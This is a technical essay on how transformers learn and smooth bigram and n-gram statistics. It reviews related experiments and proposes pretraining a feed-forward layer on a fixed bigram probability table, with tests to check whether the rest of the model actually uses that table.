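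The same tendency is harmful on independent sources. A gradient step that raises the logit of x after one history also raises it after histories with similar internal vectors, even though in these sources such histories need not have similar next-token distributions. Training then has to correct these side effects one history at a time.

Counting, by contrast, was almost ideally suited to the independent sources. Svete and colleagues drew each distribution from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which favours distributions with a few likely symbols. For such sources, apart from a small complication with the end of the string, the estimate with the lowest expected KL divergence is add-λ smoothing with λ = 0.1, one of the three values they tried. No other method could have beaten it except by luck, so the transformer's worse performance on these sources is not evidence that it is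 a poor learner in general. Natural language lies between the two kinds of source, because many words share continuations with related words, while pairs such as "Barack Obama" have to be learned individually.

Svete and colleagues also report that transformers beat a log-linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each symbol in the history. This comparison deserves little weight because the log-linear model must have been badly trained. With n = 2, it has its own logit for every pair of symbols and can represent any bigram source, yet its divergence on independent sources with 16 symbols was 59.76.

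### Fetching the history

The main difference between the feed-forward n-gram model and the transformer is that the feed-forward model receives the history directly. With n = 8 and 64 symbols, the feed-forward model had a divergence of 5.96, compared with 9.52 for the best transformer and 28.03 for a transformer with one block and one head. Across all the experiments, transformers with more blocks and more heads did better. The constructions suggest this would happen, since a single ordinary head has trouble passing on seven tokens in order. But the feed-forward model also trained for up to twice as many passes and with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons to prevent memorisation, so attention may not explain the whole difference. Dropout may also partly explain why the feed-forward model did much worse than the transformer on independent sources with n = 4, where the task requires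 memorising the table.

The transformer figures for the larger shared sources come from models with sparse attention, which can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. The divergence was higher with softmax attention, rising from 9.52 to 14.47 for n = 8 and 64 symbols, and from 33.99 to 47.79 for n = 12 and 256 symbols. The difference was small for n = 4. GPT-2 and Pythia use softmax attention, so long n-gram histories would probably be harder for them to use than the table suggests. Bigram prediction avoids this problem because it needs only the current token, which attention doesn't have to retrieve from another position.

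### Smoothing as a mixture

None of these results shows which smoothing rule a transformer follows. Svete and colleagues compared each method with the source, but two estimates can be equally far from the source and still differ from each other. Their measure is also too coarse to detect small differences. In the four-token example, the KL divergence from add-one smoothing to interpolation was 0.013 per prediction, or about 0.5 over 40 symbols, while the results for bigram sources with 16 symbols varied between sources by about 1.5.

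A better test would use the fact that smoothing rules differ in how much they trust a history. This is easiest to see for add-λ smoothing if we rewrite it as a mixture. Let c be the count of x after a history, C the count of the history itself, and V the number of possible continuations. Then

(c + λ) / (C + Vλ) = (1 − w) · c/C + w · 1/V, with w = Vλ / (C + Vλ)

Since 1 − w = C / (C + Vλ), the first term on the right is c / (C + Vλ) and the second is λ / (C + Vλ), which add up to the left-hand side. Add-λ smoothing therefore mixes the raw estimate with the uniform distribution, which has weight w.

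In the four-token example, V = 4, λ = 1 and C = 10, so w = 4/14, or 0.286. Continuation a gets 10/14 × 0.60 + 4/14 × 0.25 = 0.50, and the unseen d gets 4/14 × 0.25 = 0.071, as before. The formula also shows why add-one smoothing works badly with large vocabularies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform distribution still gets half the weight after a history has occurred 50,000 times.

Other rules move a different share of the probability. Witten–Bell smoothing, one of the counting methods that Svete and colleagues used, also depends on T, the number of different continuations seen after the history (3 in the example). A history with many different continuations is more likely to produce a new one, so the rule gives the shorter history a weight of T / (T + C). Absolute discounting subtracts a fixed amount δ from each non-zero count, which frees δT / C of the probability.

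| Rule | Share moved | Recipient | C = 10 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | V / (C + V) | Uniform distribution | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| Interpolation | Fixed | Shorter history | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Witten–Bell | T / (T + C) | Shorter history | 0.231 | 0.003 |
| Absolute discounting, δ = 0.8 | δT / C | Shorter history | 0.240 | 0.002 |

For a history that occurred ten times, the rules move similar amounts of probability. One could distinguish them by estimating the share that a trained network moves for each history and plotting it against C, the number of times that history occurred. A flat line would indicate fixed interpolation, and a falling curve would indicate one of the other rules. Checking which continuations receive the probability helps to separate those, because add-λ smoothing gives every unseen continuation the same probability, while the others give more to common ones.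 The independent sources would suit this test well. With 16 symbols, their ideal share is 1.6 / (C + 1.6), which falls from 44 per cent after two occurrences to 1.6 per cent after a hundred.

### Counts within the context

Better evidence for smoothing comes from models that estimate n-grams from the current input. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated artificial languages from random finite automata, machines that move between a limited number of states and emit a symbol at each step. Each input contains several strings from one automaton, and the test inputs come from automata not used in training. The model therefore has to infer the language from the strings in the input.

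Akyürek and colleagues found that smoothed n-gram models approximate the transformers' predictions well. The transformers developed "n-gram heads", which are induction heads that match the last few tokens instead of only the current one. Their internal vectors also encoded the input's n-gram counts better than those of other architectures. Building such heads into language models with 340 million parameters lowered perplexity on natural text by up to 6.7 per cent.

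Automata differ from n-gram models because their state can depend on symbols from much further back. N-gram-like predictions are therefore informative here, because they show that the network uses a simpler method than the true rule. A good approximation is still weak evidence that the network uses any particular smoothing rule, because all good estimates of the same source are similar.

Attention collects these counts from the current input. This is clearest in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024), where transformers without feed-forward layers learn to predict from the bigram counts in their context. Neither study shows that an early feed-forward layer smooths counts from the training corpus.

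Training also favors smoothing in the in-context tasks, where every input comes from a new source and predicting from raw counts would often give almost no probability to the symbol that comes next. The best smoothing depends on the range of sources. If the sources are Markov chains whose transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, for instance, the best prediction is exactly add-one smoothing of the counts in the context. Training a bigram table on a fixed corpus does not favor smoothing, because raw counts already give the lowest training loss.

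### Smoothing rules as training targets

The training objective can also include the smoothing. According to a theorem by Malagutti and colleagues, label smoothing, a penalty that pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution, gives add-λ smoothing when applied to n-gram models. A penalty of strength γ corresponds to λ = γ/V, where V includes the end-of-text symbol. Whether this holds depends on how often the penalty applies.

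In their proof, each distinct history receives the penalty once, however often it occurs. Writing q for the model's distribution after history h, r for the raw estimate and u for the uniform distribution, the loss for that history is

C · KL(r ‖ q) + γ · KL(u ‖ q)

The best q is (C · r + γ · u) / (C + γ). The uniform distribution u has weight γ / (C + γ), which falls as C grows, as in add-λ smoothing. For γ = 4 and C = 10, the weight is 4/14.

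But the formula in the main text of Malagutti and colleagues multiplies the penalty by C as well, which amounts to applying it at every occurrence of the history:

C · [KL(r ‖ q) + γ · KL(u ‖ q)]

The best q is now (r + γ · u) / (1 + γ), which does not depend on C. With γ = 0.4, the uniform distribution again has a weight of 0.286 in the example, but it keeps that weight even if the history occurs a thousand times. This is interpolation with the uniform distribution, not add-λ smoothing. Label smoothing in neural networks normally works in this second way, with the same penalty at every training token. Getting add-λ smoothing would require dividing the penalty at each token by the number of times its history occurs in the corpus.

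For other smoothing rules, Malagutti and colleagues propose a more general approach. They apply the rule to the corpus counts and then train the network towards the resulting smoothed distribution. A sufficiently flexible network trained this way would reproduce any smoothing rule. It wouldn't need to keep track of C, because the target already accounts for it.

They then rewrite this target as ordinary training plus a penalty with two parts, one for continuations whose probability the smoothing raises and one for those whose probability it lowers. The second part should be subtracted, since those continuations have to lose probability, but the published formula adds both. In the four-token example, the best prediction under the correct formula is the add-one column, with 0.50 for a and 0.07 for d, while the published formula gives 0.57 and 0.06. The network would still smooth, but less than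 the chosen rule requires.

The experiments do not match any smoothing rule exactly either, because Malagutti and colleagues tuned the strengths of the two parts separately, between 0.005 and 0.5, whereas the theorem requires 1. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 2.4 million tokens, and used only bigram counts for the penalties. Perplexity on unseen text was 147.1 without a penalty, 142.1 with the penalty based on add-λ smoothing, and 137.4 with the one based on Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation, which did best. The interpolation penalty also gave the best results in German-to-English translation, raising BLEU from 32.9 to 33.7.

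So even a transformer that can use the whole context benefits from smoothed bigram counts, at least when it has little training data. The gains don't show that the network's predictions follow any of the rules, because perplexity and BLEU measure only how good the predictions are. The penalty also applies to the output of the whole model, so the smoothed statistics could end up in the embeddings, the feed-forward layers or anywhere else.

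## Pretraining a feed-forward layer on a probability table written in advance

When Malagutti and colleagues trained networks towards smoothed bigram counts, the statistics could end up in any layer. Researchers could control the location by first training a single feed-forward layer to reproduce a bigram table, raw or smoothed, and then training the rest of the transformer around it on ordinary text. They would then know where the bigram predictor was without having to search the model for it.

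This would be useful even if the finished model predicted no better than an ordinary one. For example, researchers could test a search method such as Chang and Bergen's mask on a model whose right answer they already know. Training might also need less text, since language models spend their early training steps learning bigrams. No published experiment seems to have carried out all the steps, although one may exist under another name. Several experiments have tried parts of the idea.

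### Training the layer on the table

The simplest case is a layer like the first one in Pythia, which receives only the current token. Let e(h) be the embedding of the current token h, W_U the unembedding matrix and P(x | h) the table. Leaving out normalisation, the prediction from this layer alone is

q(· | h) = softmax(W_U · (e(h) + FF(e(h))))

and training adjusts the layer's weights to minimise

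Loss = −Σ_h w(h) · Σ_x P(x | h) · log q(x | h)

The weight w(h) can be the frequency of h in the corpus, which favours common tokens, or the same for every token. The loss is lowest when each row of q equals the corresponding row of P, so the layer learns whatever smoothing rule produced the table.

Suppose the target is the add-one column of the four-token example, and all four logits start at zero. If the logits can move independently, gradient descent changes each of them in proportion to P − q:

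| Continuation | Target | Prediction at the start | First change, per unit of learning rate | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.25 | +0.250 | 1.95 |
| b | 0.286 | 0.25 | +0.036 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.143 | 0.25 | −0.107 | 0.69 |
| d | 0.071 | 0.25 | −0.179 | 0 |

The final logits are correct up to a constant added to all four. The loss for this row starts at 1.386 and can't fall below 1.171, the entropy of the target.

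One could also train the layer on tokens sampled from the table. The average gradient would be the same, but the layer would need many samples to learn about unlikely continuations. Even in this small example, 48 per cent of batches of ten samples after h would not contain d. In a real table, many smoothed continuations have a probability of one in a million or less, so the layer would learn very little about the smoothing rule from sampled text. Training on whole rows of probabilities avoids this problem and takes little computation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a thousand passes over every row take about as much computation as running a one-layer model over 50 million tokens.

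### Fitting the layer into a transformer

The embeddings must be in place before this training starts, because the current token's embedding also contributes to the logits. In an earlier example, the current token was d and a tied embedding gave the four continuations logits of 0, 0, 0 and 3. A layer trained without this contribution would add 1.95, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. In the full model, d would then get a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.07.

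The unembedding shouldn't change much afterwards either, because the layer's table changes with it even when the layer's own weights stay frozen. The final normalisation can also change the table. If the other layers triple the length of the residual stream vector, normalisation divides this layer's logits by three, and the ratio of 7 to 1 between a and d shrinks to about 1.9 to 1.

With random embeddings, the layer would have to store all the bigram statistics, as in the small models of Bietti and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. But keeping random embeddings frozen would probably make the finished model worse. Embeddings copied from a trained model would avoid this problem. However, Chang and Bergen found that a linear map between trained embedding tables can already predict bigrams fairly well, so the layer would then store only part of the bigram information.

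The layer itself can stay frozen throughout, or become trainable once the other layers have learned to work with it. A compromise is to let it change but keep the original loss as a penalty:

Total loss = Loss on text + β · Loss on the table

A large β keeps the layer close to the table, and β = 0 leaves it free.

GPT-2's first feed-forward layer is harder to pretrain this way because its input also contains position vectors and the output of attention. The pretraining inputs would have to include realistic variation in both, or the layer might reproduce the table only for inputs it never receives in practice. For a trigram table, attention would also have to deliver the preceding token in exactly the form the layer was pretrained on.

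### How much of the table fits

GPT-2's full bigram table has 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, entries. The first feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights, so the table has about 535 entries per weight. Most of these pairs never occur, so this ratio overstates how much the layer would have to store. The web text described earlier contains about 130 million distinct bigrams, or 28 per weight. About 33 million of these, or 7 per weight, occur more than five times.

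The layer doesn't need to store anything about unseen pairs if something else supplies a default. Take interpolation with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and write r(x | h) for the raw estimate and P(x) for the unigram frequency. The logarithm of the interpolated probability is

log P(x) + log(1 + 0.8 · r(x | h) / (0.2 · P(x))) + log 0.2

The last term is the same for every continuation, so the softmax cancels it. An output bias, a fixed number added to each token's logit, can supply the first term. Only the middle term depends on h, and it is zero for every unseen pair.

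| Continuation | Unigram frequency | Correction to the logit | Frequency multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 1.95 | 7 | 0.56 |
| b | 0.10 | 2.56 | 13 | 0.26 |
| c | 0.10 | 1.61 | 5 | 0.10 |
| d | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

Multiplying the frequencies by 7, 13, 5 and 1 gives 2.8, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing these by their sum gives the interpolated column. Add-one smoothing doesn't need the bias, because it gives every unseen continuation a count of one, whose logarithm is zero.

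Even the seen pairs alone are too many for the layer to store exactly. If the 33 million pairs that occur more than five times were scattered without pattern among the 2.5 billion possible pairs, just listing them would take about 250 million bits, but the layer's 4.7 million 16-bit weights hold only 75 million. Real bigrams do have patterns, since similar words share continuations, so a layer can compress the list and approximate it. The smallest GPT-2's embeddings have about 38.6 million weights, eight times as many as the layer, so training them along with the layer would make the stored probability table more accurate. However, it would also spread that table over both the embeddings and the layer.

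### The rank limit and unlikely continuations

A larger feed-forward layer could store more pairs, but its output would still have to pass through the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2. Any function of one token, however complicated, therefore produces a table of logits with a rank of at most 768, or 769 with an output bias. The zero-layer transformer has the same limit.

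This limit matters less for likely continuations than for unlikely ones. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a proof that with a random unembedding matrix, there is usually a vector that gives all tokens in a small enough random set the same logit and every other token a lower one. A narrow residual stream can therefore put nearly all the probability on a small chosen set of tokens.

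The remaining probabilities are harder to control. Suppose the unembedding vectors have length one and random directions, and the layer adds ten of them, each multiplied by 10, to raise the logits of ten likely continuations. Each of the other tokens then receives a random logit with a standard deviation of about 10 × √10 / √768, or 1.1, so its probability is typically wrong by a factor of about three. Training can reduce this interference but can't remove it from every row. In the four-token example, add-one smoothing and interpolation differed by at most a factor of 1.5. A layer could therefore rank the common continuations correctly and still fail to reproduce the smoothing rule it was trained on.

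The forum post also uses a small network with one hidden layer, trained on an artificial task, to show how a network might produce such sparse predictions. The input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few chosen tokens, and the network has to give these tokens equal probability and all others none. The network learned a solution resembling a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. Each token has its own pattern of active positions. The hidden layer marks every position used by at least one chosen token, and a token gets the highest logit if all its positions are marked.

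For instance, suppose a uses positions 1 and 2, b uses 3 and 4, c uses 1 and 5, and d uses 2 and 3. If the chosen tokens are a and b, the network marks positions 1 to 4. Tokens a and b get the highest logit, while c gets a lower one because position 5 is unmarked. But d also gets the highest logit, because a covers position 2 and b covers position 3. Such false positives are rare when the patterns are long enough. In a bigram model, they would give an unseen continuation as much probability as a common one, which none of the usual smoothing rules would do.

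The network in the post stores one pattern per token, but not which tokens follow which. Its input already specifies the right answers. A bigram layer would first have to retrieve the set of continuations for each current token, and those sets take up most of the storage. The post says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Layers written to store facts

Hand-coded lookup layers can store associations between inputs and outputs. In a typical test, each pair of input tokens has one randomly chosen correct label, and the layer succeeds if that label gets the highest score. This only requires ranking the correct label first, whereas a bigram layer has to get the size of every probability right. Trained weights have also stored several times more of these random associations than hand-coded weights in the same architecture, which is a reason to train the bigram layer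 instead of calculating its weights.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an improved formula that works inside transformers. When the embeddings point evenly in all directions, the number of facts a layer can store grows with its size at the best possible rate. For other embeddings, the capacity depends on their geometry. Layers built this way need 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number of facts for use in a transformer.

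An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), comes closer to the proposal because it examines how the rest of a transformer uses such a layer. With a few changes to the architecture, one-layer transformers could recall at least 99 per cent of the stored facts. Packing more facts into a layer made it harder for the transformer to use. The best sign that a layer would be hard to use was a high Lipschitz constant, which means that a small change in the layer's input can greatly change its output. This could be a problem for a pretrained layer in GPT-2, where attention shifts the input slightly from one context to the next.

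The paper also replaced the fact-storing layer with one that held entirely different facts. In an artificial language task, the transformer then produced the new facts, and its cross-entropy on all other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. So the rest of a network can learn to use one feed-forward layer as a replaceable store of facts. The same swap would be a good test of a bigram layer, because the predictions would change if the model relied on the table.

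### Token frequencies in the output bias

The closest experiment with corpus statistics used a much smaller table. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) set the output bias to the logarithms of the unigram frequencies before training. If all other contributions to the logits are zero, the model predicts token frequencies from its first step. An ordinary network takes hundreds or thousands of updates to reach that point.

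They tested this on machine translation, using transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers. On five of six datasets, their models' final BLEU scores were comparable to or better than those of models with the usual zero bias or no bias. Their models also reached higher scores earlier in the first 20,000 updates on five of the six.

The bias stayed trainable, but its values hardly changed. Meister and colleagues removed it after training to test whether the rest of the network had also learned the frequencies. An ordinary model still gave higher average log-probabilities to frequent tokens when they were the correct answer. This trend appeared to reverse in the model that had started with the frequencies, so much of the frequency information was evidently stored in the bias and not in the other weights. Of all the experiments here, this is the best evidence that a network can build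 on statistics it receives in advance without duplicating them in its other weights.

However, the bias may have kept its frequencies partly because it learns so slowly. Even when it started at zero, it barely moved, and the network learned the frequencies in other weights. This is probably because the Adam optimiser moves every weight by a roughly similar amount at each step, so the hundreds of weights that multiply the final vector can together change a token's logit much faster than its single bias can. A feed-forward layer has millions of weights that can learn quickly, so it could lose its table much sooner.

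Meister and colleagues suggest extending the idea to bigram or trigram models. Li and colleagues did something similar by adding 5-gram scores to the network's logits, but their n-gram model was separate from the network.

### Generated data before text

Other researchers have pretrained whole transformers on generated data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The algorithms included removing duplicates from a random sequence, merging two sequences and sorting numbers. The table shows the number of generated tokens and the share of ordinary tokens that a model then needed to match one trained only on ordinary tokens.

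| Data | Ordinary tokens in full | Generated tokens | Share of ordinary tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (documented code) | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math (informal mathematics) | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

When the amount of ordinary data stayed the same, adding 2.1 million generated tokens, or 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, was enough for a clear improvement in all three cases. More generated data didn't always help. The largest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, still improved.

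To find out which pretrained weights helped, Jiang and colleagues kept only those in the attention layers or only those in the feed-forward layers, and reset the rest to random values. On natural language, keeping only the feed-forward weights worked best. A model that did so needed 42 per cent of the C4 tokens, compared with 55 per cent for one that kept all the pretrained weights. Keeping only the attention weights worked best on undocumented code, while documented code and mathematics generally benefited most from keeping both.

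The result for natural language is encouraging because something in the feed-forward weights stayed useful when the training data changed to text. It can't have been a table of continuations for particular tokens, because Jiang and colleagues gave the token embeddings new random values before training on text, which would have made any such table unreadable. Preserving a bigram table would require keeping the embeddings too. They say it is still unclear how abstract data improves these layers.

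Keeping pretrained feed-forward layers can also hurt accuracy. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, taught tiny transformers to copy sequences and then trained them to find an item in a long list. Models that kept all the pretrained weights reached 18.8 per cent accuracy, while models that kept only the attention layers reached 99.0 per cent. All the weights remained trainable, but the models that kept everything evidently didn't unlearn the unhelpful part before training ended. A bigram layer should fit its later task better, since ordinary text has those bigram statistics.

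### Better starting values without a function

Pretraining can also help by changing the overall size of the weights, even if no learned function survives. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured this by comparing different starting weights for T5-Small, a 60-million-parameter transformer, on six tasks, including summarisation and code translation. They scored the results on a scale from 0 per cent for random starting weights to 100 per cent for full pretraining on natural text.

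| Starting weights | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps on Wikipedia | 77% |
| LIME, a set of artificial reasoning tasks | 67% |
| Removing duplicates from a sequence | 65% |
| Copying a sequence | 46% |
| Only the mean and spread of each weight matrix | 39% |
| One lower value in the normalisation before attention | 21% |

The 39 per cent result came from replacing the weights of a model trained to remove duplicates with random ones that had the same mean and standard deviation for each set of parameters. This destroys whatever the model had learned to compute, yet the new weights still gave more than half the benefit of the originals. The next result came from an even simpler change, lowering a single starting value throughout the model. An improvement after pretraining is therefore poor evidence that the model still uses the pretrained function.

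The problem may be smaller for feed-forward layers. When Wu and colleagues adjusted only the scale of the feed-forward weights, they found no significant gain. But they tested this on only two of the six tasks, with a different kind of transformer, so a bigram experiment would need its own control.

Shuffling the weights within each layer is one such control, because it keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. In the algorithmic tasks of Jiang and colleagues, shuffling removed most of the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues found that language modelling was less sensitive to shuffling, so the size of the weights may explain part of the gain there. A stricter control would train a second layer on a wrong table that gives each token the continuations of another token with a similar frequency. The two layers would learn to make equally sharp predictions and would probably have weights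 of similar size. If both layers helped the model equally, the benefit would not come from the table's content.

### Later training

The proposal also depends on what happens to the table once the whole model trains on text. If the layer remains trainable, the table may no longer be the best output for it to contribute. Suppose that only a and b can follow h, and that h occurs equally often in two kinds of context. a follows h 99 per cent of the time in the first and 21 per cent in the second. The bigram table gives a the average probability, 0.60, which is 0.41 in log-odds (the difference between the two logits). To match the probabilities in each context, the full model must produce log-odds of 4.60 in the first and −1.32 in the second.

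If the layer keeps the table, later layers have to add 4.19 in one context and −1.73 in the other. If the layer moves to the midpoint of 1.64, they only have to add 2.96 in the first context and subtract 2.96 in the second. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would tend to push the layer toward the midpoint because that makes the largest correction smaller. The layer alone would then give a probability of 0.84, which no longer matches the table, even though neither the corpus nor the quality of the full model's predictions had changed. This kind of drift might also help explain why bigram subnetworks become less compact during ordinary training.

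If the layer already holds a correct table, other weights get little training signal to relearn it. In the gradient analyses described earlier, the first steps write bigram statistics into every matrix that can hold them, because the model's average error after each token is the difference between the bigram distribution and a uniform one. A correct table brings that average error close to zero, leaving other weights to learn only what the layer couldn't store, mainly the less common pairs. Meister and colleagues' result fits this account.

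Freezing the layer prevents drift but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the table. The layer adds a fixed vector for each token, and a later feed-forward layer that can identify the token could learn to subtract that vector. The table would then still be verifiable in the weights but have no effect on the predictions.

Finally, the first feed-forward layer normally has other functions. In GPT-2 Small, its output serves as the token's effective embedding, and in other models early layers help combine several tokens into words. A layer trained only on bigrams would give similar outputs for tokens with similar continuations, even when later layers have to distinguish those tokens. The original embeddings would still be in the residual stream, so a model trained with such a layer from the start could probably adapt. One could also reserve only half of the neurons for the table, or add a separate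 layer for it, as Engram adds lookup tables beside the ordinary layers.

### A direct test

A small model with Pythia's design would be enough for a first test. One could train four versions on the same text with the same embeddings. The first would have an ordinary feed-forward layer in its first block, the second a frozen layer with the correct table, the third the same layer left trainable, and the fourth a trainable layer with the wrong table. Comparing their losses would show whether the table's content helps and how much freezing the layer raises the loss.

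One could test the third model at regular intervals during training by running the layer on every token and measuring how far its predictions have moved from the table. Each test would have to include the direct path, and should measure common and rare continuations separately because the rank limit affects them differently. In the second model, one could replace the frozen layer after training with one that holds bigram counts from another corpus, such as legal text. If the model relies on the table, its predictions should shift towards legal continuations wherever the wider context leaves the next word open, and it should still be able to repeat a name from earlier in the text.
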